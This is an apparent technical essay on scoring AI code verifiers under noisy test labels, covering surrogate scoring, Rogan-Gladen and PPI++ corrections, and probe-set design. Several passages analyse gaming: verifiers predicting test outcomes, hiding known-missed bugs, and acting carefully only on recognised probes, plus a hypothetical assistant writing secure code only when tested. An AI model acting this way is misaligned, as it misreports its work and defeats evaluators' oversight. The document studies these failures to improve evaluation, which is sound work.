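A verifier that can't tell which bugs the tests catch still does best by reporting "fail" when it finds one. Since 80% of wrong programs have the right label, "fail" scores 2.00 on average and "pass" scores 0.33. But a verifier that learns which bugs the tests tend to miss can score higher by reporting "pass" for any type of bug they catch less than 40% of the time. The scoring then rewards predicting the test results instead of judging the code.

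Models that write code already learn from rewards of this kind. One SWE-Gym task was to add a warning about an outdated feature of pandas, a data-analysis library. The task description didn't specify the warning's text, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact words. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence earned the reward. Four of the other six failed only because of the wording.

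Memorized details can also help a model predict what the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled it from a later version of Django in its reasoning. A verifier that had memorized similar details could match labels based on narrow tests without examining whether a program does what the task asks.

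### Surrogate scoring rules

A scorer who knows how often the labels are wrong can adjust the payments so that the errors cancel out on average. The adjusted payments are called surrogate scores. Liu and Chen proposed this method in the paper that introduced the 1/Prior score, and *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) developed it further.

Let e1 be the share of correct programs with the label "incorrect", and e0 the share of incorrect programs with the label "correct". Narrow tests increase e1, and weak tests increase e0. Under an ordinary payment rule with true labels, a given report would earn S1 if the program is correct and S0 if it is incorrect. The scorer needs two new payments for that report: R1 when the label is "correct" and R0 when it is "incorrect". Their average should equal the ordinary payment in both cases:

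- for a correct program: (1 - e1)R1 + e1R0 = S1
- for an incorrect program: e0R1 + (1 - e0)R0 = S0

Multiplying the first equation by (1 - e0) and the second by e1, then subtracting, eliminates R0. This gives the first payment, and similar steps give the second:

R1 = [(1 - e0)S1 - e1S0] / (1 - e1 - e0)

R0 = [(1 - e1)S0 - e0S1] / (1 - e1 - e0)

The denominator is the test suite's Youden's J, because the suite passes a share 1 - e1 of correct programs and fails a share 1 - e0 of incorrect ones. If J is zero, the labels carry no information about correctness and no correction is possible.

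Suppose e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.2, and the ordinary rule pays 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The surrogate payments are:

| Report | Label is "correct" | Label is "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | 1.143 | -0.286 |
| "Fail" | -0.143 | 1.286 |

An incorrect program has the right label 80% of the time, so a "fail" verdict on it scores 0.8 × 1.286 - 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a "pass" verdict scores 0.2 × 1.143 - 0.8 × 0.286 = 0. These are the scores the verdicts would get with true labels. On balanced probes, the running example's verifier averages 0.72 per probe if the scorer ignores the label errors. With the surrogate scores, it averages 0.80, which is its real accuracy.

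The formula works for any proper scoring rule. With the ordinary Brier score, the verifier's best report is the probability that the label is "correct". After a "fail" signal on balanced probes, that is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.2, or about 0.29. With the surrogate version, the best report is again the probability that the code is actually correct, 0.125.

But the adjustment makes the payments noisier. Liu and colleagues show that the variance for a given report is inversely proportional to the square of the test suite's J. In this example, the surrogate payments have about twice the variance of unadjusted ones. If J were 0.4, they would have more than six times the variance.

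### When the repair fails

The scorer needs e1 and e0, and the audits don't provide them. OpenAI counted flawed tasks, which doesn't give e1 because a task with a narrow test can still accept many correct programs. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of passing patches that are wrong, whereas e0 is the share of wrong patches that pass. Suppose 26.1% of passing patches and all failing patches are wrong. Then e0 is 0.21 if half of all patches pass, but 0.06 if a fifth pass. The scorer would therefore need separate rates for each new mix of programs.

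Using the wrong error rates distorts the verifier's incentives. If the scorer sets payments assuming that tests pass 20% of wrong programs (e0 = 0.2), but weak tests pass 40%, a verifier earns an average of 0.29, instead of 0, for passing a wrong program.

Liu and Chen show how to estimate the error rates from reports alone. Their method uses how often one reporter gives a particular answer on a task, and how often two or three reporters all give it. It needs many tasks, and the scorer has to know whether more than half of the programs are correct. It also assumes conditional independence, and shared errors between verifiers undermine that assumption.

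Even knowing the exact error rates isn't enough if the verifier's mistakes correlate with the test suite's. Liu and colleagues prove that a surrogate score rewards truthful reports if the noisy label and the reporter's signal are conditionally independent. A verifier that generates and runs similar tests violates this condition because it tends to miss the same bugs. In the extreme case, its verdict always equals the label. With e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.2 on balanced probes, such a verifier has a real accuracy of 0.85 but an average surrogate score of 1.21, while a perfect verifier averages only 1.00.

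The condition also fails if a verifier can recognise a bug that the tests always miss. For the median function tested only on odd-length inputs, the surrogate score is -0.143 for reporting "fail" and 1.143 for reporting "pass". The verifier therefore loses 1.29 by reporting the bug, compared with 1 under the ordinary rule. The repair corrects for the average bug, so it strengthens the incentive to stay silent about a bug that the verifier knows the tests will miss.

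### Better labels and what they cost

Stronger tests reduce e0 directly. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which strengthened tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They also turned their own counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks, but these caught only about 25% of the wrong patches in a later sample. Because new tests can also be too narrow, they kept a test only if the reference fix and every patch not counted as wrong passed it.

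When a test is too narrow, the scorer can relax it or add the missing requirement to the task description. Zhang and colleagues mostly tried the second approach, and 184 of 588 repair attempts succeeded. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. The researchers removed the tasks they couldn't repair.

Models trained on the audited tasks solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and 2.7 points more on SWE-bench Pro, than models trained on an equally large and difficult set of original tasks. Filtering out tasks that the base model never solved, without an audit, gave no such gain. The filtered set still contained flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, and lacked the hard but sound tasks in the audited set. The experiment couldn't separate the effects of these two differences. These results are for models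 that write code, not for verifiers, but they suggest that auditing training tasks can be worth the effort.

Human review can find both kinds of error, but it is expensive and imperfect. OpenAI's first screening required more than 5,000 reviews and still let through at least 82 flawed tasks. Language models could reduce the cost. In the SWE-Gym audit, two models rated tasks without running any code, and their initial ratings matched the final verdict on 91% and 95% of tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy because the ratings helped determine the final verdict.

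A formal proof can show that a program meets a specification for every possible input, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right test cases. But whoever writes the specification can make the same two errors. If the specification defines the median as the middle element of the sorted list, a proof could certify the faulty function. If it requires one sorting method, a correct function that uses another would fail. Proofs are therefore most practical for small programs with precise requirements and least practical for bug reports that leave details open.

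A scorer who can't check every label can review a random sample from each label group. Suppose 550 of 1,000 probes are labeled "correct" and 450 "incorrect". Reviewers examine 100 from each group and find that 18 of the programs labeled "correct" are wrong and 11 of those labeled "incorrect" are right. Scaled up to all 1,000 probes, that is about 99 wrong programs labeled "correct" and 50 right ones labeled "incorrect". About 500 programs are therefore actually right and 500 wrong, so e0 is about 99/500, or 0.20, and e1 is about 50/500, or 0.10. The scorer can use these rates in the surrogate formula, and can use the same 200 reviewed programs to check whether the verifier errs more often on those the tests mislabeled.

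## Correcting a benchmark score with the verifier's error rates

A verifier can grade far more programs than anyone could label. Suppose a developer gives a new model 1,000 programming tasks and has the running example's verifier (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7) judge one program for each. The verifier passes 700. The developer could report a score of 70%, but wrong passes and wrong fails rarely cancel out. The error rates from a probe set make it possible to estimate how many of the programs are really correct. (If some of the probes have wrong labels, the developer has to adjust those rates first.)

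Uncorrected scores for code can be far off. In one experiment in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, a Qwen coding model judged its own solutions to BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. It accepted 71.7% of the solutions, but only 40.2% passed the benchmark's tests.

### Undoing the verifier's errors

Let θ be the share of the model's programs that are correct. The verifier passes a share q1 of those and a share 1 - q0 of the others, so:

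pass rate = θ × q1 + (1 - θ) × (1 - q0) = (1 - q0) + θ × (q0 + q1 - 1)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate + q0 - 1) / (q0 + q1 - 1)

In the example, this is (0.70 + 0.70 - 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 - 1) = 0.40/0.60, or 66.7%. This matches the observed 70% pass rate: out of 1,000 programs, the verifier would pass 600 of the 667 correct ones and 100 of the 333 incorrect ones, for a total of 700. Rogan and Gladen published this formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen correction, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

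The denominator is Youden's J. This verifier would give a model with no correct programs a pass rate of 30% and a perfect model 90%, so its scores span only 60 percentage points. It overstates the score of any model with a true pass rate below 75% and understates the score of any model above that. Dividing by J restores the full range but also magnifies every error. If the measured pass rate is one point too high, the corrected score is 1.7 points too high. For Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort, which had a J of 0.16 in the study by Shen and colleagues, the same one-point error would make the corrected score more than six points too high.

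### How uncertain the corrected score is

The developer has only estimates of q1 and q0. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that judge other models' answers, and include this uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 - p)/n + (1 - θ)² × q0(1 - q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 - q1)/m1] / J²

Here p is the pass rate, n is the number of programs graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct probes. The first term comes from grading a limited number of programs, and the other two come from measuring the verifier on a limited number of probes. With 100 probes of each kind, the example gives:

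(0.00021 + 0.00023 + 0.00040) / 0.36 = 0.0023

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 4.8 points. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before computing the interval, which makes it more reliable for small samples. Here the interval runs from about 57% to 77%.

Three-quarters of the variance comes from the probes. Even if the verifier graded an unlimited number of programs, the standard error would be 4.2 points. A weaker verifier increases the standard error. It would be 5.4 points with the rates that Shen and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, and 14.5 points with those for Haiku at low effort.

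In this example, the corrected score is typically further from the truth than the raw one. The raw score is 3.3 points too high on average, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so its typical error is about 3.6 points. But grading more programs wouldn't reduce the 3.3-point bias, and an interval that doesn't account for it is misleading. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates as the running example, using 1,000 answers and 200 probes, 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

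Dividing the probes unequally can reduce the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest testing about ten probes of each kind first, then choosing the rest so that:

m0 / m1 = (1/p - 1) × √[(1 - q0) / (1 - q1)]

For a pass rate of 70%, this gives 85 incorrect and 115 correct probes, which is hardly better than an even split. But if the verifier passed only 35% of the programs, most of them would be incorrect and q0 would matter much more. The rule would then give about 153 incorrect and 47 correct probes, and the standard error would fall from 7.5 points to 6.2.

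### Labelling the model's own programs

The developer could instead use the 200 labels on a random sample of the model's programs and ignore the verifier. The standard error would then be √(0.667 × 0.333/200), or 3.3 points, compared with 4.8 for the corrected score. The corrected score would need about 670 balanced probes to be as precise.

This is because a label on one of the model's programs gives the developer direct information about the model, while a label on a probe is information about the verifier. The developer then uses that information to interpret verdicts that only partly depend on correctness, and the formula divides the resulting error by J.

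Lee and colleagues work out when the correction makes better use of the labels than estimating accuracy from the labels alone, assuming that verdicts are free and unlimited. If q1 and q0 are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be better. Even then, it is better only for models of middling accuracy. With both rates at 0.9, the model must get between 17% and 83% of its programs right. For the running example's verifier, labels alone are better whatever the model's accuracy. With GPT-6 Astra's checkers on the code tasks in VerifierBench (q1 = 0.78, q0 = 0.98), the correction would be better for a model with an accuracy between about 5% and 69%, although these values of q1 and q0 come from only 47 tasks.

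The study's real data are people's preferences between chatbot answers, not judgments of code. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Combining labels with verdicts

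A developer who labels 200 of the model's programs doesn't have to discard the verdicts on the other 800. Suppose 130 of the 200 labelled programs are correct (65%) and the verifier passes 136 of them (68%). It passes 564 of the remaining 800 (70.5%). The labelled programs therefore seem to have been slightly worse than the rest, and the developer can raise the estimate of 65% to allow for this:

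estimate = share correct among labelled + λ × (pass rate of unlabelled - pass rate of labelled)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the verifier. With λ = 1, the method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), and the estimate is 67.5%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the estimate's variance. Here that λ is about 0.51, which gives 66.3%. It is roughly 0.63 × 0.8, because a program that passes the verifier is 63 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that fails, and 80% of the programs are unlabelled.

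*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. Its formulas and the earlier ones give these results for the running example with a budget of 200 labels.

| Method | What the developer labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 100 correct and 100 incorrect probes | 4.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 200 of the model's programs | 5.0 points |
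| Labels alone | 200 of the model's programs | 3.3 points |
| PPI | 200 of the model's programs | 3.3 points |
| PPI++ | 200 of the model's programs | 2.8 points |

PPI gives this verifier's verdicts too much weight and gains almost no precision over using the labels alone. PPI++ is as precise as an estimate from about 288 labels alone. If the verifier were useless, the best λ would be zero and PPI++ would return the share of labelled programs that are correct, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction would divide by a number close to zero.

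Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method with equally few assumptions is more precise than PPI++. In their simulations with 2,000 items, up to 10% of them labelled, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

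They then compared the methods on people's votes from Chatbot Arena, again not code data. The votes covered three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair and 10% of them labelled. The average width of a 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction, whose intervals therefore covered most of the range from 0 to 1. Even with PPI++, the judges' verdicts seem to have added little, since the usual formula gives a width of 0.23 to 0.26 from the same number of labels alone. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

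Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the ones being scored. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI is biased if the labelled set has a different share of correct answers than the set being scored. On a balanced probe set, the running example's verifier passes 60% of programs although only 50% are correct. PPI would therefore subtract ten points from the model's pass rate and report 60% instead of 66.7%. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias because it uses only q1 and q0 from the probe set. So PPI++ is the better method when the labels are on the model's own programs, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is better when they come from a ready-made probe set.

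### Ranking models with shared error rates

Ready-made probes are convenient for comparing many models, because the scorer can measure q1 and q0 once and use them to correct every model's score. But if the verifier's errors depend on which model wrote a program as well as on whether the program is correct, the correction can rank one model above another that is equally good.

Suppose models A and B both get two-thirds of their programs right, and the scorer measured the verifier's error rates on A's programs. Model B's bugs are subtler, so the verifier catches only 55% of its incorrect programs.

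| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| q1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| q0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Pass rate | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Score corrected with A's rates | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Score corrected with the model's own rates | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The correction makes the comparison worse by widening the difference between the scores from 5 points to 8.3. If each model wrote 1,000 programs and the scorer used 100 probes of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 15 points. The scorer would conclude that B is better, and grading more programs would narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

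Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If a scorer uses A's rates to correct B's score, the result is too high by:

[θ × (B's q1 - A's q1) - (1 - θ) × (B's q0 - A's q0)] / A's J

Here θ is B's true accuracy. The example gives (1/3 × 0.15)/0.6, or 0.083. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the labels still come only from model A. Fiedler shows that, with such labels, PPI++ gives the right answer only if λ equals 1/J, even when the rates do carry over. With that λ, PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction.

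Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, so these data don't involve code either. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions with written reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The scorer had labels only for Qwen's answers and used the judges' error rates on those answers to correct both models' scores. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

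| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Corrected with Qwen's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | -0.127 | -0.330 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | -0.115 | -0.218 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | -0.046 | -0.089 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | -0.038 | -0.057 |

In all four cases, the correction moved the estimate further from the truth, and its 95% interval lay entirely below zero. In biology, this happened mainly because the judges accepted Qwen's good reasoning more often than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

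Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the estimates remained uncertain. For biology with Mistral Large, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was -0.002, with an interval from -0.635 to 0.528. PPI++ with labels from both models correctly put Gemma 3 ahead in biology, but by 0.13 to 0.15, about three times the true difference. In mathematics, it came within 0.012 of the true value for both judges.

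Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. In biology with Mistral Large, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. In mathematics the interval included zero, yet the shared rates still produced a false difference. The same could happen in the example above, where the interval for the difference in J would run from about -0.01 to 0.31 even with 100 correct and 100 incorrect probes from each model.

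Two models can also have the same J and still need different corrections. If the verifier were more lenient with model B, with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.65, J would be 0.6 for both models, but correcting B's score with A's rates would again overstate it by 8.3 points. A scorer should therefore compare q1 and q0 separately. Fiedler's reporting checklist makes this possible by asking for both.

No published study appears to have measured this ranking error for code, but there are reasons to expect it. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites built mainly from model-written code missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. *DevBench* reviewed a code judge's mistakes and found 12 cases in which the judge overrated a completion containing unrequested code, such as extra helper functions. A model that often adds such code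 could therefore get a higher pass rate without being better.

The same model's error rates can also differ between benchmarks. The Qwen coding model from the start of this section judged its own programs much more accurately on LiveCodeBench than on BigCodeBench. The published figures imply that q1 was about 0.8 on both benchmarks, but q0 was 0.69 on LiveCodeBench and only 0.35 on BigCodeBench. Correcting the BigCodeBench score with the LiveCodeBench rates would give 83%, but the true figure was 40%.

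A judge with high overall accuracy can still rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge whose verdicts match the labels 90% of the time can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by the same amount. That level of agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart. The paper also ranks ten leading models on MMLU, treating Llama 3 70B's answers as correct. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but the order was very different from the true one.

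### How many labels a verifier can save

Labelling some programs from every model avoids the problem of shared rates, but it requires new labels for each model. Dorner and colleagues ask how far a judge can reduce that number. They first show that the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, each label counts for at most:

1 / (1 - ρ²)

labels used alone. In the running example, with two-thirds of the programs correct, ρ² is 0.38 and the limit is 1.6. The 200 labels can therefore never be worth more than about 320.

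Their main theorem says that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this factor can't exceed 2. In other words, a judge can save at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it gives. The result assumes that:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and so is each verdict. (A slightly weaker version allows graded verdicts.)
- The labels are correct and cover a random sample of the model's answers.
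- The method gives the right score on average, without assuming anything about the judge's errors on this model.

In the paper's main examples, the judge answers the same questions as the model, so the two accuracies are directly comparable. For a code verifier, we can compare the share of its verdicts that match the labels with the share of the model's programs that are correct. The same limit then holds for any verifier that passes correct programs at least as often as incorrect ones.

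To see why, suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 900 of them correct, and a verifier judges 90% of the 1,000 correctly. The verifier makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are incorrect programs. Its verdicts are most useful if all its mistakes are false alarms, where it fails a correct program. It then fails 200 programs, only half of them incorrect, which gives ρ² = 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. If the verifier instead misses 50 incorrect programs and fails 50 correct ones, the factor is only 1.25. For models that are right at least half the time, the best possible factor under this condition is twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches 2 only as accuracy approaches 100%.

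A verifier that is more accurate than the model can still save less than half of the labels. The running example's verifier judges 83% of the programs correctly when 67% of them are correct, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the factor is only 1.6. If the same verifier grades a model that gets 95% of its programs right, the factor falls to 1.18. The saving shrinks as models improve, unless the verifiers improve too.

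Dorner and colleagues measured the actual savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The savings rarely exceeded a factor of 2, and did so only when one of the best models at the time judged much weaker ones. Neither benchmark measures how well models judge code.

No direct reply to the theorem appears to have been published. Later methods can save more labels by assuming more about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates (q1 and 1 - q0) into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. The Rogan-Gladen correction is an extreme case, because a scorer that already knew q1 and q0 exactly would need no labels for the new model. In the running example, 1,000 verdicts would then give a standard error of 2.4 points, lower than PPI++ achieves with 200 labels.

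This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only methods that work whatever the judge's error rates on the new model are. The extra saving comes from assuming that rates measured on other programs apply to the new model. A scorer can test that assumption only by labelling some of the new model's programs, and a small test can miss differences large enough to change a ranking. When two models' scores are close, it is therefore safer to label a random sample from each and use the verdicts only to refine the estimates.

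## How far probe results carry over to other code

A verifier's error rates on a probe set are estimates, and how close they are to its real rates on similar code depends on the number of probes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on the error that holds whatever the real rate is. If a scorer draws m probes independently at random, then:

P(measured rate is wrong by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(-2mε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side can be at most 0.05, so m must be at least ln(40)/(2ε²). This gives 185 probes for an error of less than 10 percentage points and 738 for less than 5. The scorer needs that many correct programs to measure q1 and as many incorrect ones to measure q0. Measuring J to within 10 points requires 369 programs of each kind.

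These numbers are conservative because they assume the least favourable error rate. For the running example's specificity of 0.7, about 320 incorrect probes are enough to keep the error below 5 points, using the usual normal approximation. However, VerifierBench showed that verdicts on the same task tend to agree, so several programs for one task provide little more information than one.

### How long a probe set stays useful

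The number of probes needed grows slowly with the number of verifiers tested on them. To measure one rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the scorer needs 185 probes. To keep all the rates within that margin at the same confidence, it needs 300 probes for ten rates and 415 for a hundred.

This holds only if the developers chose their verifiers before seeing any results. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a prompt on 100 incorrect probes and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if every version has a true specificity of 0.70, the best one will score about 0.81 by luck.

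Reuse also makes probes less secret, because the supplier running the verifier can keep a copy of every program it receives. Suppose the scorer has a bank of 1,000 probes and draws 185 at random for each check. The supplier will have seen about 64% of the bank after five checks and 87% after ten. If the scorer also reveals which verdicts were wrong, the supplier learns the labels too.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested secret samples from a fixed bank as a way to check a software tool's identity, rather than for grading. AI agents choose tools by their descriptions, but someone can copy a trusted tool's description or change the software behind it. ProbeID therefore records a trusted tool's responses to a bank of test inputs. Later it secretly draws some of those inputs, sends them to the tool on offer and compares the responses. A version of Hoeffding's inequality gives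 the number of inputs needed.

For eight tools whose replacements behaved differently on some inputs in the bank, a test for identical responses accepted 0.6% of replacements when it used 32 inputs and none when it used 64 or more. Two other replacements differed only on inputs outside the bank, and they passed every time, however many inputs the researchers drew. A code probe set has the same limitation. If none of its incorrect programs contains a concurrency bug, 738 probes are no better than 100 for testing whether the verifier can find one. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the collection from which the scorer draws the probes, and it extends to a user's code only if the collection is itself a random sample of that code.

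### Probes that the verifier can recognise

A verifier that can tell probes from ordinary tasks can score well by being careful only on the probes. Even partial recognition can have a large effect. Suppose 5% of tasks are probes, and that 80% of the probes but only 20% of the ordinary tasks look like textbook exercises. A task that looks like a textbook exercise then has a 17% chance of being a probe, compared with 1.3% for any other task.

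Under the balanced payment, the running example's verifier gains 0.6 from examining a probe, and examining any program costs it 0.02, so examining a program is worthwhile only if the chance that it is a probe is above 1 in 30. The verifier examines all programs that look like textbook exercises and passes the rest without reading them.

| | Probes | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share examined | 80% | 20% |
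| q1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| q0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| J | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The scorer measures a J of 0.48 on the probes, four times the value on the tasks that matter to the user. The scorer would have to raise the share of probes to just over 12% to make examining every program worthwhile.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show how much weaker a test can be when the AI recognizes it. They imagine a coding assistant with a 50% chance of having harmful goals. If a harmful assistant wrote insecure code on a random 1% of tasks, passing 1,000 tests would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can tell tests from real use, it can write secure code in every test, so passing provides no evidence and the chance stays at 50%.

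The paper cites cases of language models correctly recognising that they were being evaluated, and in one case why. The researchers describe models' scores at the time on benchmarks of this ability as non-trivial but not particularly impressive, and they expected the scores to improve.

A verifier can perform better on probes than on other code without deliberately strategizing. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved simulated organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by measuring it in special test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else. A developer who rewards a verifier only on probes could similarly produce one that is careful only with code that resembles the probes. Probes from public benchmarks are especially risky, because a model may have seen the tasks and their solutions in training.

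### Labels obtained after the report

A scorer can keep the verifier from recognizing probes by using the random spot checks described earlier and obtaining labels only after the verifier reports. These checks randomly sample the user's own code, so the measured rates apply to that code without any assumption about similarity. Each label is used for only one check, so there is no bank of labeled tasks to keep secret.

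The drawback is the work of labeling the chosen programs, which may have vague requirements and no tests. A random sample also contains few examples of the rarer label. If 95% of the user's programs are correct, the scorer has to label about 3,700 to find 185 incorrect ones.

Labelling more of the programs that failed verification helps only partly. It finds more incorrect programs per label: in the earlier batch with 95% correct programs, 27% of those that failed were incorrect, compared with 1.7% of those that passed. But the bugs the verifier missed are all in programs that passed, and the scorer has to find some of them to measure q0.

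Labels prepared in advance take less work to reuse, which matters if a supplier can change its verifier without notice. Chen and colleagues tested 59 real tools repeatedly over eleven weeks, and the responses from seven changed even though the researchers had kept the software versions the same.

A scorer can also use the two kinds of label together, comparing probe results with a small random sample of ordinary tasks to check whether the verifier treats probes differently. In the example above, q0 is 0.56 on probes and 0.14 on ordinary tasks. With 50 incorrect programs from each source, that gap is about five standard errors. Logs can provide a warning without any labels, because a verifier that runs the code on most probes but on few ordinary tasks is probably recognising the probes.

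### A new benchmark or programming language

Even a verifier that can't recognise probes may do worse on unfamiliar code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, two models judged their own programs with a single "yes" or "no". As the previous section described, the Qwen coding model was much worse at rejecting incorrect programs on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench. It also did worse in other programming languages. The published figures for LiveCodeBench problems that the researchers posed in three languages imply these rates:

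| Language | q1 | q0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| C++ | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Java | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Specificity hardly changed here, but the model rejected about half of the correct C++ and Java programs. Moving to another benchmark had mainly reduced specificity. Since either specificity or the acceptance rate for correct programs may change, a scorer can't apply a standard correction for unfamiliar code.

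The researchers also looked for internal signals that could indicate when a verdict was unreliable. One was the probability the model gave its own answer. Another came from a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. For a third, they found a small part of the activations that controls the verdict, meaning that copying it from one program's run into another's transfers the verdict. They trained a classifier on that part alone.

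Each signal's score is its AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for the Qwen model. The third and fourth columns are for signals developed on LiveCodeBench, and the last two are averages over the three languages.

| Target | Signal | Tested on LiveCodeBench | Tested on BigCodeBench | Same language | New language |
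|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the verdict right? | Answer probability | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| | All activations | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| | Verdict-controlling part | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Is the program correct? | Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | All activations | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| | Verdict-controlling part | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

On BigCodeBench, the trained signals no longer showed which verdicts to trust. In a new language, the verdict-controlling part worked best for the first model, but no signal was significantly better than the others for the second model, gpt-oss-20b. Predictions of whether the program was correct carried over better. They scored about 0.65 on BigCodeBench, close to what the same signals scored when the researchers developed them on that benchmark.

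Much of this success came from recognising hard problems rather than wrong programs. When the researchers compared only programs for the same problem in a new language, the scores for program correctness fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. For the Qwen model, classifiers tested within the same language scored 0.89 whether they used activations from before the model had written any code or from after it had processed the program.

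A probe set that mixes easy and hard tasks can overstate how well a verifier judges programs. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of programs correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A verifier that passes every program for an easy task and fails every program for a hard one passes 90% of correct programs (q1 = 0.9) and fails 90% of incorrect ones (q0 = 0.9). Its J, q1 + q0 − 1, is therefore 0.8, although it never reads a program. If the scorer uses equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs for each task, its J drops to 0.

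Both models judged without reasoning first, which put gpt-oss-20b at a disadvantage. On 498 programs, reasoning raised its balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%.

### Selecting programs that pass

Verifiers often judge many attempts at a task so that a user can keep one that passes. If few attempts are correct, most of those that pass can be wrong even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose only 5% of attempts at a hard task are correct. Of 1,000 attempts, the running example's verifier passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 285 of the 950 incorrect ones. Only 45 of the 330 programs that pass, or about 14%, are correct, compared with 82% when 60% of attempts were correct. An agent that keeps trying until something passes needs about three attempts on average, and its final program has the same 14% chance of being correct.

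Checking a program a second time helps if the verifier's mistakes are random each time. Every further pass then triples the odds that the program is correct, and the probability rises to 32% after two passes and 59% after three. A second pass adds no information if the verifier always misses the same bugs and always rejects the same correct programs.

### How training finds blind spots

Blind spots, the errors a verifier makes every time, matter more when a developer trains a code-writing model on the verdicts. This training makes any kind of program more common if it passes more often than average.

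Suppose the running example's verifier checks a batch in which 60% of programs are correct. It passes the 30% of incorrect programs that contain a bug it never detects, and it catches all other bugs. Its false alarms are random, so each correct program passes with probability 0.9. In a simplified model of training, each new batch has the same mix of programs as those that passed in the previous batch.

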